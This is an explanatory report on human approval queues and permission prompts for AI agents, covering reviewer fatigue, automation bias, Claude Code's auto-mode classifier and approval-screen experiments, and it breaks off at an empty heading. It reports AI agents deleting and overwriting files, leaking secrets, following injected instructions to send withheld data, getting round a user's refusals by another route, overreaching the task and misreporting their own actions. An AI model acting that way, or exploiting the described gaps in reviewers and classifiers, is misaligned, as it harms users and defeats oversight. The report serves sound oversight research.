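# Designing human approval queues for AI decisions across email, phone and other channels

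## What an approval queue is and how it fails

An approval queue is a list of actions, drafts or decisions that an AI system has proposed and a person must approve or reject. Insurers, hospitals, public offices and software teams use these queues when they want the speed of an AI system but do not want it to send, pay, delete or decide alone. Each item is a request, and the person who reviews it is the handler, who may be a claims handler, nurse, caseworker or developer. People in the field often call this arrangement a "human in the loop".

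### One refund, from proposal to payment

A customer of a travel insurer writes that her airline cancelled a flight, and asks for the $240 she paid. An AI system reads her message and her policy, concludes that the policy covers the loss, and drafts an email promising the money within five days. The email would commit the insurer to paying, so the software holds it for approval. Later, a claims handler opens the request, checks the cancellation notice against the policy and clicks "approve". The software sends the email and starts the payment.

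OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, a piece of documentation for programmers, sets out the same cycle in software terms. When the AI system calls for a sensitive action, the program records an interruption instead of carrying the action out, and saves its state. The organisation's own application collects the yes or no, and the program resumes from the saved state, days later if need be. (The sample code, which is there only to show the mechanics, approves every pending item in a loop. The program needs an answer before it can go on, and it has no way to tell whether anybody read the question.)

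The selection rule determines that the refund waits while a routine "we have received your claim" goes straight out. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a formula that holds an action if its estimated chance of success is below a threshold, it is irreversible, or its cost exceeds a set limit. With a limit of $100, the $240 refund waits. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) uses standing rules, which are decisions made in advance about a whole class of actions. The software first blocks whatever a "deny" rule covers, then lets through whatever an "allow" rule covers, and sends the rest to a person. *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, guidance from Amazon's cloud-computing business, AWS, adds that fixed logic should make the final decision on whether an action waits, because hostile text in the customer's email could lead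 a language model to rate the request as low-risk.

The channel is how the request reaches the handler and the answer comes back, such as an entry on the claims screen, an email or a phone notification. The evidence is what the handler sees beside the draft. AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* calls for a description of the action, the AI system's reasoning, an assessment of the impact and a history of the steps so far. For the refund, the evidence should include the policy clause and the account the money is going to. If the screen shows only the polite email, the handler can judge little more than its tone.

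An approval queue can offer more answers than yes or no. LangChain, which makes software for building AI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks in several steps), offers four: approve, edit, reject with feedback, or respond in words. Our handler might edit $240 down to $210 and leave the rest unchanged. "Respond" is for answering a question from the AI system. LangChain warns against using it to refuse an action, because the AI system receives the reply as a successful result.

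If nobody answers a request, the timeout setting determines what happens. In LangChain's software, an unanswered request stays pending. A sample expense workflow from Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, waits seven days. AWS recommends passing the request to a second reviewer or falling back to a safe default, typically blocking the action. Blocking is a sensible default for a deletion, but it is less obviously safe for the refund, because a customer with a valid claim gets nothing if the reviewer is away.

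The last part is the record, which AWS says should include the reviewer's identity, the times of the notification and response, the action, the decision and any escalation. This information is worth keeping, but it doesn't show whether the handler read anything before approving the refund.

### The ignored queue and the rubber stamp

A queue is ignored when handlers do not open its requests or do not answer them in time. The damage is easy to see because work stalls, customers write again, and the number of waiting requests climbs. AWS suggests monitoring that number for this reason.

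Rubber-stamping means approving requests without examining them. It is much harder to spot, because a short queue with prompt answers looks healthy. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) concludes that if approvals are pro forma, the AI system is more autonomous than the written policy allows. In that case, the insurer thinks a person decides its refunds, but the AI system decides them and the queue only delays payment.

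The obvious fixes for an ignored queue and for rubber-stamping work against each other. To get an ignored queue moving, a manager can send alerts to phones, set targets for response times or add an "approve all" button. These produce more answers per hour, mostly because reviewers read less before each answer. To stop rubber-stamping, the manager can show more evidence or require a written reason, and both take time. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) measured the extra time with 80 volunteers who approved or denied actions proposed by an AI agent. With a conventional short prompt, the median decision took 16.3 seconds, and participants approved 55.0% of the requests they should have refused. When they saw the user's original instructions and a full log of earlier steps, the median rose to 38.6 seconds and the share of bad requests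 approved fell to 32.5%. At those speeds, a hundred requests take about 27 minutes with the short prompt and about 64 with the instructions and log. An office that adds the log without hiring anyone or removing any requests will make better decisions but have a longer queue.

Sending a reviewer more requests can also let more dangerous actions through. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulated a reviewer who is perfectly reliable for a certain number of requests, then loses two percentage points of reliability with each further one, down to a floor of 20%. With a capacity of 25 requests, the safest setting sent the reviewer 64% of a set of 125 actions and let 42% of the dangerous ones through. Sending everything let 57% through. The simulation involved no human participants and assumed the fatigue curve, so it doesn't show whether real reviewers tire in this way. The absolute figures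 are also high because Turan weighted the set towards hard cases. It still seems plausible that routine requests use up attention the reviewer needs for dangerous ones.

Sometimes the handler resolves the conflict by turning off the queue. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzed 290 reports about AI agents and users' files. Of these, 80 involved automatic approval, which some users had switched on to avoid hundreds of prompts per session.

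### Habituation and automation bias

Why would a conscientious person approve without looking? Psychology offers two mechanisms, and they call for different remedies.

Habituation is the weakening of attention to a prompt that keeps recurring. The standard scientific definition, which *Habituation to pain* takes from a 2009 paper by Rankin and colleagues, is "a behavioral response decrement that results from repeated stimulation", excluding tiredness of the senses or muscles. *Optimal information gain at the onset of habituation to repeated stimuli* lists its hallmarks, including that the response fades faster when the stimulus is frequent or faint and recovers at least partly after a long enough pause. These patterns do not come from research on approval prompts, but if they apply there, they suggest that a stream of small boxes that look alike is close to the worst design, and that time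 away from the queue should help.

Writers on AI agents usually use the term "approval fatigue", which covers both habituation and tiredness. The two are hard to separate in practice. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that paid testers of the company's coding assistant blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, and either could explain the drop. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), both Anthropic and the AI company Perplexity have named approval fatigue as a core vulnerability of confirmation prompts.

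Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when available evidence contradicts it. The formal definition by Mosier and colleagues, which *Michael is better than Mehmet* quotes, covers two kinds of error. In a commission error, a person follows wrong advice. For example, a handler approves a draft that promises $240, although the policy on the same screen caps the payment at $200. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the machine did not flag it. For example, the airline has already repaid the customer, but the handler does not check because no warning appears.

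Experience only partly protects people from accepting an AI's wrong suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers gave the correct rating 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. An earlier review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), concluded that automation bias affects novices and experts alike and that neither training nor instructions prevent it.

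Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2011) note in *Automation bias* that most research on clinical decision support finds better performance overall, but that people tend to overlook the new errors the software introduces. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, correct computer alerts reduced prescribing errors by 58.8%, and incorrect support increased them by 86.6%. When the software failed to raise an alert, participants missed 28.7% more errors than a comparison group without the software.

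Habituation develops over repeated requests, but automation bias can affect even the first decision a handler makes. Sending handlers fewer requests should therefore reduce habituation a good deal, but probably reduce automation bias less, because that bias depends on what handlers see and whether they see the AI system's answer before forming their own view.

### Why a high approval rate proves nothing alone

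The approval rate, which a manager will probably check first to see whether handlers are reading requests, is almost useless without three other numbers. The base rate is the share of requests that should be refused. The unsafe approval rate is the share of those requests that the handler approves, and the legitimate approval rate is the share of sound requests that the handler approves. Hossain and colleagues report the last two as a pair because an interface can achieve a low unsafe approval rate by making people refuse everything.

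Suppose that 1,000 requests arrive and 20 of them are bad, a base rate of 2%. Three handlers each work through the lot:

| Handler | Bad requests approved (of 20) | Sound requests approved (of 980) | Overall approval rate | Unsafe approval rate | Legitimate approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful: refuses 18 bad requests and no sound ones | 2 | 980 | 98.2% | 10% | 100% |
| Reads nothing and approves everything | 20 | 980 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
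| Refuses 18 sound requests and no bad ones | 20 | 962 | 98.2% | 100% | 98.2% |

The careful handler and the one who reads nothing are 1.8 percentage points apart. The careful handler and the one who refuses exactly the wrong requests are not apart at all. The reason is visible in the formula:

overall approval rate = base rate × unsafe approval rate + (1 − base rate) × legitimate approval rate

If 2% of requests are unsafe, approving all of the unsafe ones instead of none raises the overall approval rate by only two points. Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts in Claude Code, but that figure alone could reflect either careless review or excellent review of mostly harmless commands.

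In *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses, 2026), 68 health professionals, mostly nurses, accepted or rejected AI recommendations about fictional patients. They accepted 374 of 748 wrong recommendations, an unsafe approval rate of 50%, and rejected 112 of 680 correct ones, a legitimate approval rate of about 83.5%. (Choudhury and colleagues counted 50 missing answers as rejections.) If those rates held in the queue of 1,000, reviewers would approve ten bad requests and reject about 161 sound ones.

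The experiment's results probably would not hold in a real approval queue. More than half of the recommendations in the experiment were wrong, and participants learned after every case whether they had chosen correctly. If 2% of requests are bad, a claims handler sees 49 sound requests for each bad one and may never learn how any of them turned out. That handler would probably refuse fewer sound requests and miss more of the bad ones than the participants did.

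An office cannot calculate its unsafe approval rate from its own records, because nobody has marked which requests were bad. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* recommends collecting response times, edit rates, rejection rates and the quality of a sample of reviews. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, treat falling review times with constant approval rates as a warning sign. These measures can suggest a problem, but to estimate the rate, somebody has to judge requests a second time. Because a random sample of 100 would contain only about two bad requests, some designers plant harmless requests with known faults.

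### What each channel allows

The channel a request arrives through limits how well anyone can examine it. The entries below describe common arrangements, most of which an organisation can change.

| Channel | Does it interrupt? | How much evidence fits? | How fast is an answer expected? | What record remains? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program prompt | Yes; the task stops until the user answers | A command or a few lines | Seconds | An entry in the program's log, if it keeps one |
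| Inbox | Barely; the request waits among other messages | A page or more, with attachments | Hours to days | The message and the dated reply |
| Chat | Somewhat; newer messages soon push it out of sight | A few lines and a link | Minutes to hours | The conversation, for as long as the organisation keeps it |
| Phone notification | Yes, wherever the handler happens to be | One or two lines | Seconds to minutes | The time of the tap, and often little about what the screen showed |
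| Live call | Yes; a caller is waiting | What the handler can hear, or glance at while talking | Immediately | A recording or transcript, if somebody made one |
| Case-management screen | No; the handler has to go to it | The whole file | Hours to weeks, depending on office targets | The handler's name, the time and the decision, stored with the file |

Channels that interrupt the handler generally have little room for evidence, while those with more room depend on the handler checking them. Handlers are therefore more likely to tap an answer too quickly on a phone and to neglect requests in an inbox, although enough volume can cause either failure on any channel. AWS partly avoids this problem by separating the alert from the decision. The software first stores the AI system's reasoning and source documents, which are too large for a notification, and the handler then reads them and answers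 in the same signed-in interface. For the $240 refund, the handler's phone would show one line and a link, with no "approve" button until the policy and the cancellation notice are on the screen.

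## Permission prompts in coding agents

A coding agent is an AI system that reads and changes files and runs shell commands on a developer's computer. Shell commands are typed instructions that can do almost anything on a machine, from listing a folder to erasing a disk. The approval queue is about as simple as one can be, since it holds a single request and the agent stops until the developer answers.

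Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* describes Claude Code's old default, which was to ask for approval before every file write and every shell command. Only reading needs no approval in that mode, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*. Say a developer asks the agent to fix a failing test. The agent reads the code, proposes a change to one file and waits for her approval. Once she approves, it proposes running the test and waits again. If she has gone to lunch, nothing happens until she comes back.

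Claude Code users approved nearly all permission prompts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* put the approval rate at 93% in March 2026, and the company's August figure was 97%. Neither account gives the number of prompts or the period covered, so the rise may come from different samples rather than laxer users. Users rejected 39% of plans for a whole task, compared with 3% of single requests. This may be because they read plans but not commands, though the two kinds of request also differ in several other ways.

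### Getting rid of the prompts

Claude Code users can avoid some permission prompts by writing allow-rules, which are standing rules that let a named kind of command run without asking. Anthropic found that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the terminal version had written at least one allow-rule for shell commands, and that the share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

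A narrow rule can be perfectly sensible, for example one that lets the agent run a project's tests and nothing else. Most of these rules were not narrow. Five percent allowed any shell command, and another 43% covered interpreters such as Python, which are programs that execute whatever script they receive. A developer who allows every Python command has also allowed file deletion, because a Python script can delete files. (Anthropic's wording leaves it unclear whether the 5% and 43% are shares of all active users or of those with a rule. On the first reading, nearly everyone who wrote a rule wrote a very broad one. On the second, about half of them did, or roughly 24% of all users.)

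About 62% of users had either clicked "don't ask again" on a shell command or used bypass mode, which turns off nearly all prompts, and 25% of interactive sessions started in bypass mode. The 97% approval rate therefore covers only the prompts that remained. These may be less routine, which would make such a high rate more worrying, but the users with the broadest rules also contribute the fewest prompts, and Anthropic's figures aren't enough to separate the two effects.

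### What a command does not reveal

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examines 290 public reports, dated February 2024 to March 2026, about 13 coding agents, most often Claude Code (97 reports) and OpenAI's Codex (61). Of these reports, 158 describe confirmed harm, 49 demonstrate an attack, and 83 point out a flaw without showing damage. Among the 207 cases of harm or attack, agents overwrote files in 44%, deleted them in 39% and leaked secrets in 17%. Where the report made clear whether the user could recover, 40% involved permanent loss of at least some data.

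*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* counts the user's review as a contributing cause in 105 of the 290 reports. Of those, 80 involved automatic approval and 31 involved prompts that did not make clear what the command would do, with a few reports in both groups.

Permission prompts can be hard to assess even when the task is trivial. In one example, Codex asks to replace one word in one file by running a dense one-line script that checks whether the file exists, prints an error if it doesn't, makes the replacement and searches for the result. Codex also offers to stop asking about the script's editing command, which can edit other files too. Short requests can be just as opaque. Approving `python3 setup.py` authorizes whatever code is in the file, even though the command looks routine. An ordinary build command can trigger a malicious component that reads the developer's login key.

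Even a reviewer who reads `python3 setup.py` with complete attention learns hardly anything about whether to allow it, so laziness doesn't fully explain poor approval decisions. Reviewers need different evidence for such requests.

The study's 80 cases can't show that automatic approval is more dangerous per session than clicking "yes" by hand, because people post reports when something has gone wrong and nobody counted the uneventful sessions. Only the first 100 reports were labelled entirely by hand. An AI agent labelled the full set, and the researchers reviewed its output.

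YoloFS, a filesystem for coding agents, moves most of the review to the end. It holds an agent's changes aside until the user has reviewed the changed files and accepted them. It interrupts the user earlier only for actions that can't be undone, such as reading a secret key. On 11 tasks with hidden harmful side effects, the agents noticed and reversed the damage in eight. In the other three, the harmful changes stayed in the final batch, where the user could still reject them, though a tired user might miss them.

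### What developers say they do

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 people who use coding agents and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permission requests. Respondents could choose more than one answer. About 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skim them, and 21% said they approve by default. About 32% said they check which file the request names, and 25% said they look mainly at the command or the title.

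Some 77% of respondents said they check more carefully when a request would write, delete or gain administrator powers, and 64% said they do so when the request is unexpected. But a third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that constant prompts defeat the purpose of a fast tool because "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

The developers judged requests mostly by whether the action fitted the task, how much it could affect and whether they could reverse it. For instance, 67% were less likely to allow an action that did not match what they had asked for. These criteria seem reasonable, but a bare command often lacks the information needed to apply them.

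Developers who approve everything may still be supervising the agent. In the survey, 69% said they interrupt or redirect the agent while it works, and 52% said they check the result at the end. The Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements by Anthropic showing that experienced users approve automatically more often but also interrupt more often. Checking afterwards may be enough for a mistake in a file with a saved earlier version, but it is no use for a leaked password.

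One developer who was interviewed had refused several requests from Codex, after which the agent stopped asking and continued by another route. The developer couldn't tell whether the new route respected the refusals. Salerno and colleagues recommend that tools distinguish between refusing a single action ("don't read this file") and ruling out a whole approach ("don't do anything that needs my password"), because a plain "no" button doesn't show the agent which one the user means.

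All of this is self-reported by volunteers whom the researchers found through professional contacts and social media. People with strong views about permissions were probably more likely to take part, and few people like to describe themselves as careless. In the same survey, 70% said they pay close attention to permission requests.

### One dangerous command among the harmless ones

Anthropic tested what people do when a permission request really is dangerous. Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 professional testers for what they understood to be a coding study, run in an environment built for the purpose. They knew they were being evaluated, but not that the evaluation concerned permission prompts. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded the tester's answer. Only the displayed text changed, so approving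 the command did no harm.

The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Anthropic also gave the same commands to the classifier behind its "auto mode", a second AI model that decides whether an action may go ahead. It blocked 937, or 89%. The two disagreed on 806 commands. The classifier blocked 800 that a person had approved, and people refused 6 that the classifier allowed. The remaining numbers follow by subtraction:

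| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

The right-hand column bears on the popular idea that a person should back up the automatic check to catch what it misses. The classifier missed 116 commands, and the testers caught 6 of them. Adding these testers after the classifier would have raised the total caught from 937 to 943.

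The drop in refusals during a session, from about 17% to about 5% after 50 prompts, comes from this experiment, and the classifier's rate stayed flat. But even the early 17% means that testers were approving about five in six dangerous commands near the start, before repetition had much time to work. Shorter sessions or more breaks would therefore have fixed only a small part of the problem. (Anthropic doesn't say whether chance determined when the dangerous prompt appeared. If it didn't, the people who reached 50 prompts may also have differed from the rest, for instance by clicking faster.)

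Anthropic had a clear interest in the outcome, because it ran the study while preparing to change its product's default from human approval to the classifier. It published the counts, which is more than many companies do, but it also chose the commands. Since Anthropic decides what its classifier should block, its own list of "clearly dangerous" commands will tend to suit that classifier.

The setting is a bigger reason for doubt, because the testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose if a command wiped the machine. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 82% of developers said they were more likely to grant permission in a controlled or isolated environment, much like the one used in the test. The testers would probably refuse more requests on a laptop that held their own photographs. However, volunteers in the experiment by Hossain and colleagues still approved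 55% of the bad requests when they saw a short prompt, even though their whole task was to judge requests.

Each session also had only one dangerous prompt. This is realistic in that bad requests are rare in practice, and it avoids teaching people to expect them. But it means each tester contributed a single yes or no, so it's impossible to tell from the data whether everyone catches one dangerous command in seven, or a seventh of people catch nearly all of them and the rest catch none. The difference matters a lot to a manager, who could solve the second problem by choosing the right reviewers.

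Finally, Anthropic does not report how often either side approved legitimate actions in this experiment. The direction of the result probably holds despite these objections, because the gap is so wide and the classifier's false alarms look rare in other tests. But the 13.6% figure is a poor estimate for developers at work.

### The flagged sessions

Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real sessions from May and June 2026. The sessions came from accounts that had agreed to let the company use their data, and its safety systems had already flagged them for review. An AI model graded each session from 0 to 10 on the severity of the harm and on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. On the severity scale, 0 meant fully reversible harm, such as overwriting a scratch file, and 7 meant damage such as deleting rows from a live database. Harm of severity 7 or more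 that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of sessions in auto mode.

These are real projects with real stakes, unlike those in the experiment. But users chose their own mode, and people doing delicate work on live systems may well prefer to approve by hand. That difference in work alone could produce more serious accidents in the manual group.

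Anthropic's percentages are shares of flagged sessions, so they can differ even if the two modes are equally safe. Suppose each mode has 10,000 sessions, six of which cause serious harm. If the safety systems flag 95 manual sessions and 250 auto sessions, including all the harmful ones, the shares are 6.3% and 2.4%. These counts are invented, and nothing suggests that the flagging was so uneven. But without knowing how many sessions each mode had and how many the systems flagged, we can't turn the percentages into a risk per session, so they are weak support for the experiment.

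### How auto mode decides

Anthropic introduced auto mode as an option for some customers in March 2026 and started making it the default on its individual and Team plans on August 14. The edition of *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) checked against the software on November 12 lists it as the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan. Manual approval is still the starting mode for unattended runs and for organisations using the configuration for American health-privacy law.

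Take a case from Anthropic's own log of incidents. A user asks the agent to "clean up old branches", meaning old parallel versions of the code. The agent lists the branches on the shared server, picks out those that match a pattern and issues a command to delete them. The current documentation from Anthropic sets out a fixed order of checks:

1. Claude Code applies any standing rule (deny, ask or allow) that covers the action. While auto mode is on, the software ignores allow-rules broad enough to permit arbitrary code, including the Python rules that so many users had written.
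2. Actions that only read, and edits to files inside the project folder, mostly go ahead. A few sensitive files, such as the agent's own settings, are exceptions.
3. Almost everything else goes to the classifier. It compares the action with what the user asked for and with a list of dangerous categories, such as mass deletion or sending data to an unknown destination.
4. If the classifier blocks the action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue.
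5. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. Auto mode resumes once the user approves the action in question.

The branch deletion reaches the third check, and the classifier should block it. The request was vague, the deletion is irreversible, and the user may have meant only the local copies.

In the design that Anthropic described in March, the classifier makes up to two passes. The first is a quick yes-or-no decision, with instructions to err on the side of blocking. The second runs only if the first blocks the action, and it reasons through the case before deciding. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands. It does not receive the agent's explanations, which might persuade it to make a bad decision, or the contents of files and web pages, where an attacker could hide instructions. When Anthropic tried including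 both, the classifier did worse on real cases of agents exceeding their instructions. This result seems to conflict with the common advice to show human reviewers the AI system's reasoning, although it may not apply to people.

Some decisions still go straight to the user. If the agent tries to delete a critical folder, such as the user's entire home directory, the terminal shows a prompt with a two-minute countdown, which stops if the user presses any key. If nobody responds, Claude Code refuses the deletion and the agent carries on with other work. After three unanswered prompts, it refuses such deletions without asking. A user can also lift many of the classifier's blocks by approving the specific action in the conversation. "You can force-push" (overwrite the shared history of the code) is too vague because it doesn't name the branch.

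### How often auto mode is wrong

In March, Anthropic published error rates for three sets of actions:

| Test set | Error | First pass alone | Both passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real actions from Anthropic employees' sessions | Harmless action blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions that exceeded what the user had authorized | Dangerous action allowed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to send data outside | Dangerous action allowed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

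The second pass removes most of the false alarms but also lets more of the dangerous actions through. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but treated weak evidence of consent as sufficient. For example, when a user said "clean up the PR" (pull request, a proposed set of code changes), the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the shared history. Human approvers could easily make the same mistake.

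With only 52 cases, the 17% is imprecise, and a standard 95% interval runs from roughly 9% to 30%. The rules have also changed since. In March, the default list blocked changes sent directly to a project's main branch, but the current documentation allows them unless their content breaks another rule. In unattended runs, Anthropic's March design shut the agent down after too many blocks, whereas the current software refuses the action and lets the agent continue.

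Even with a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, most of the actions the classifier blocks could be harmless, because dangerous actions are rare. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, then out of 10,000 actions the classifier would stop about 8 of the 10 dangerous ones and about 40 harmless ones, so five blocks in six would be mistakes. A single mistake matters little, since a wrongly blocked agent usually just tries something else, but frequent mistakes could teach users to approve blocked actions without checking them. Still, people who review only blocked actions would have a much stronger reason to read them, because they would find a real problem about one time in six, compared with one in 1,000 under the old prompts.

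Outside firms have also tested the classifier at Anthropic's request. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, the share of Apollo's attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic never saw some of these attacks, which makes the improvement more believable.

A second test, by Trajectory Labs, provides very little evidence of what auto mode adds, because the models already resisted almost every attack without it. None of 720 attempts to hijack the agent through hidden instructions succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But in bypass mode, which has no classifier, the average success rate against Anthropic's latest models was only 0.09%.

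The classifier is almost certainly an improvement on bypass mode, or on a person who approves nearly everything. But Anthropic wrote in March that auto mode is "arguably" a step backwards for someone who reviews every action carefully, and in August it still recommended that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. This advice is right, but the experiment gives little reason to think that people will review well just because the stakes are high.

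### Why plans get refused more often

In plan mode, Claude Code explores the project and writes a proposal before it edits anything. The user then approves the proposal or sends it back. Bengio and colleagues list reviewing plans before execution among the possible responses to approval fatigue. Users reject 39% of plans, which suggests that plans are where people still pay attention.

Part of the gap may come from what counts as a rejection. The refusal option in the current version reads "No, keep planning" and prompts the user to tell the agent what to change. A user who likes most of a plan but wants a different file name has to choose it. Anthropic doesn't specify in its account whether it counted those answers as rejections. If it did, a good share of the 39% consists of requests for edits. The equivalent in a claims office would be a handler who corrects an amount before sending the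 letter.

Plans also contain more to object to. Suppose that users object to 3% of individual steps, the same rate at which they refuse single requests, and that their objections are independent. They would then object to at least one step in about 39% of 16-step plans (1 − 0.97¹⁶ ≈ 0.39). Real plans don't consist of 16 independent steps, and the result matches Anthropic's figure only because of the number of steps chosen. But the calculation shows that a gap of this size could arise even if people examined plans no more closely than commands.

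There are reasons to think that they do examine them more closely. All are conjecture, since nobody in these studies varied one feature at a time:

- A plan is in ordinary language and describes the task, so the developer can compare it with what she wanted. This matches how the developers in the survey say they judge requests, and the 31 reports of uninformative prompts show what happens when the text doesn't allow it.
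- A plan comes once per task, and command prompts may come dozens of times, which gives habituation less to work with.
- Refusing a plan is cheap because no work has started. Refusing a command halfway through can leave a job in pieces.
- Developers often choose plan mode themselves, and the ones who do may be those who want to review.

An experiment could settle much of this by planting a dangerous step in a plan. Anthropic's study planted only dangerous commands, so it measured how often people catch those but not how often they catch dangerous plans. The 39% therefore shows that people push back on plans, but not whether they push back on the right ones.

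Even a user who reads the plan carefully learns only what the agent intended when it wrote the plan. Two interviewees told Salerno and colleagues about agents that stayed within their permissions but did more than the task required, for example by changing other projects in the same workspace. The first option on Claude Code's plan prompt is normally "Yes, and use auto mode", which accepts the plan and leaves later commands to the classifier. Users can also approve a plan by accident, because Shift+Tab, which usually switches between modes, approves the plan when the prompt is open.

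## What an approval request should show, and when to ask

Neither a plan nor a command prompt shows the pending step beside the user's original instructions. Salerno and colleagues concluded that permission systems should keep what an agent may do separate from what the user asked for. Designers therefore have to decide what to show with each request and when to ask during a long task.

### A permitted step that completes a forbidden task

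Suppose a user asks an AI agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the external auditor "summary totals only". A vendor's note among the documents contains hidden instructions that lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks permission to send report.csv to the auditor.

Nothing in that request looks wrong. The agent may send files, the auditor is an approved recipient, and the file has an ordinary name. But if the user clicks "approve", the auditor gets exactly what she said to withhold. Hossain and colleagues, who devised the example, call this a cumulative violation, because a reviewer can recognise it only by relating the request to earlier steps. A local violation, such as a payment to a forbidden recipient, is visible in the request itself. (A claims office has the same problem when a $240 payment is within every limit but is the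 second payment for the same flight.)

Their answer is an approval screen called the Cumulative Consent Ledger. It follows four design principles:

1. Restate the user's intent. The screen quotes the original restriction, "summary totals only", word for word, so that the reviewer doesn't have to remember it.
2. Bind the approval to the exact action. The screen shows the tool, file and recipient as the software recorded them, and the software checks again if any of them change after the review.
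3. Compose the consequence. One statement above the buttons joins the pending action to its history. It explains that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and that sending it would give it to the auditor. It does not call this a violation, so the reviewer still has to compare it with the restriction.
4. Keep every claim checkable. The reviewer can open the recorded events behind the statement, and the screen shows missing evidence as missing.

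The second principle matters because an agent can describe its own work incorrectly even when no attacker is involved. In another study of people supervising agents, described below, an activity list recorded the agent clicking July 4 in a hotel calendar, but the screenshot showed July 9 selected.

To write the consequence statement, the software has to know where report.csv came from. It records every call that the agent makes and keeps a graph of which files derive from which. Each new file inherits the ancestry of everything the agent read in order to write it:

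ancestry(new file) ⊇ ancestry(input 1) ∪ ancestry(input 2) ∪ …

This is deliberately cautious, since the agent may have read a file without copying anything from it. It also isn't enough to settle the invoice case. A file that really contains only totals is still derived from the raw rows, so the record must also show whether the agent copied the rows or added them up.

The software uses that record to classify a proposed action as allowed, a violation, or unknown if the history is incomplete. In the experiment, the researchers hide this verdict from the reviewer to test how people judge evidence.

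### Four screens for the same requests

Hossain and colleagues recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and assigned 20 to each of four screens. After two practice requests, each volunteer judged 12 more, six legitimate and six that broke the user's restrictions. The requests involved email and calendars, cloud documents, and procurement, and came from tasks of up to 12 steps. Each group of 20 therefore made 120 judgments of legitimate requests and 120 of bad ones.

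| Screen | What it showed | Unsafe approval rate | Legitimate approval rate | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional prompt | A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact action | The same, plus the actual tool, file and recipient | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Chronological log | The same, plus the user's restriction and every earlier step in order of time | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
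| Ledger | The same facts as the log, organised by the four principles | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from showing people more facts. Adding the exact tool, file and recipient cut unsafe approvals by 11.7 percentage points and took about 7 more seconds. Adding the restriction and the log cut them by another 10.8 points but took about 15 seconds. An office that can make only one change now should probably start by showing the exact tool, file and recipient, which most software already has.

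The log and the ledger contained the same facts, so comparing them tests the effect of organisation. Volunteers approved 39 bad requests with the log and 29 with the ledger. After adjustment for the type of task, its length and the order of the requests, the rate of unsafe approvals was 7.9 points lower with the ledger, with a 95% interval from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher. Better organisation may well help, but the experiment doesn't establish that it does, and the researchers hadn't registered their analysis in advance. The evidence for a time saving, of about 5.4 seconds per decision, is slightly stronger, although the interval only just excludes zero.

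Legitimate approvals fell as the screens became richer, and when bad requests are rare that loss can outweigh the gain. Take the earlier queue of 1,000 requests, 20 of them bad. If the rates in the table held there, replacing the conventional prompt with the ledger would stop about six more bad requests and refuse about 57 more sound ones. Whether this is a good trade depends on what each mistake costs. Refusing a sound email is cheap if the agent can simply redraft it, while refusing a valid insurance claim harms a customer. (The rates would not hold exactly, because the volunteers saw as many bad requests as good ones and may have been unusually suspicious.)

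Even with the ledger, people approved almost a quarter of the bad requests. When the violation depended on a chain of several intermediate steps, people made seven unsafe approvals out of 30 with the log and the same number with the ledger. Hossain and colleagues suspect that one sentence is too short to explain a file that passes through several other files, and suggest a small diagram or a step-by-step derivation instead. Reading the evidence was also more work, with the log scoring 44.3 and the ledger 43.0 on a standard workload questionnaire, compared with 27.3 for the conventional prompt.

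### Evidence that can expose the fault

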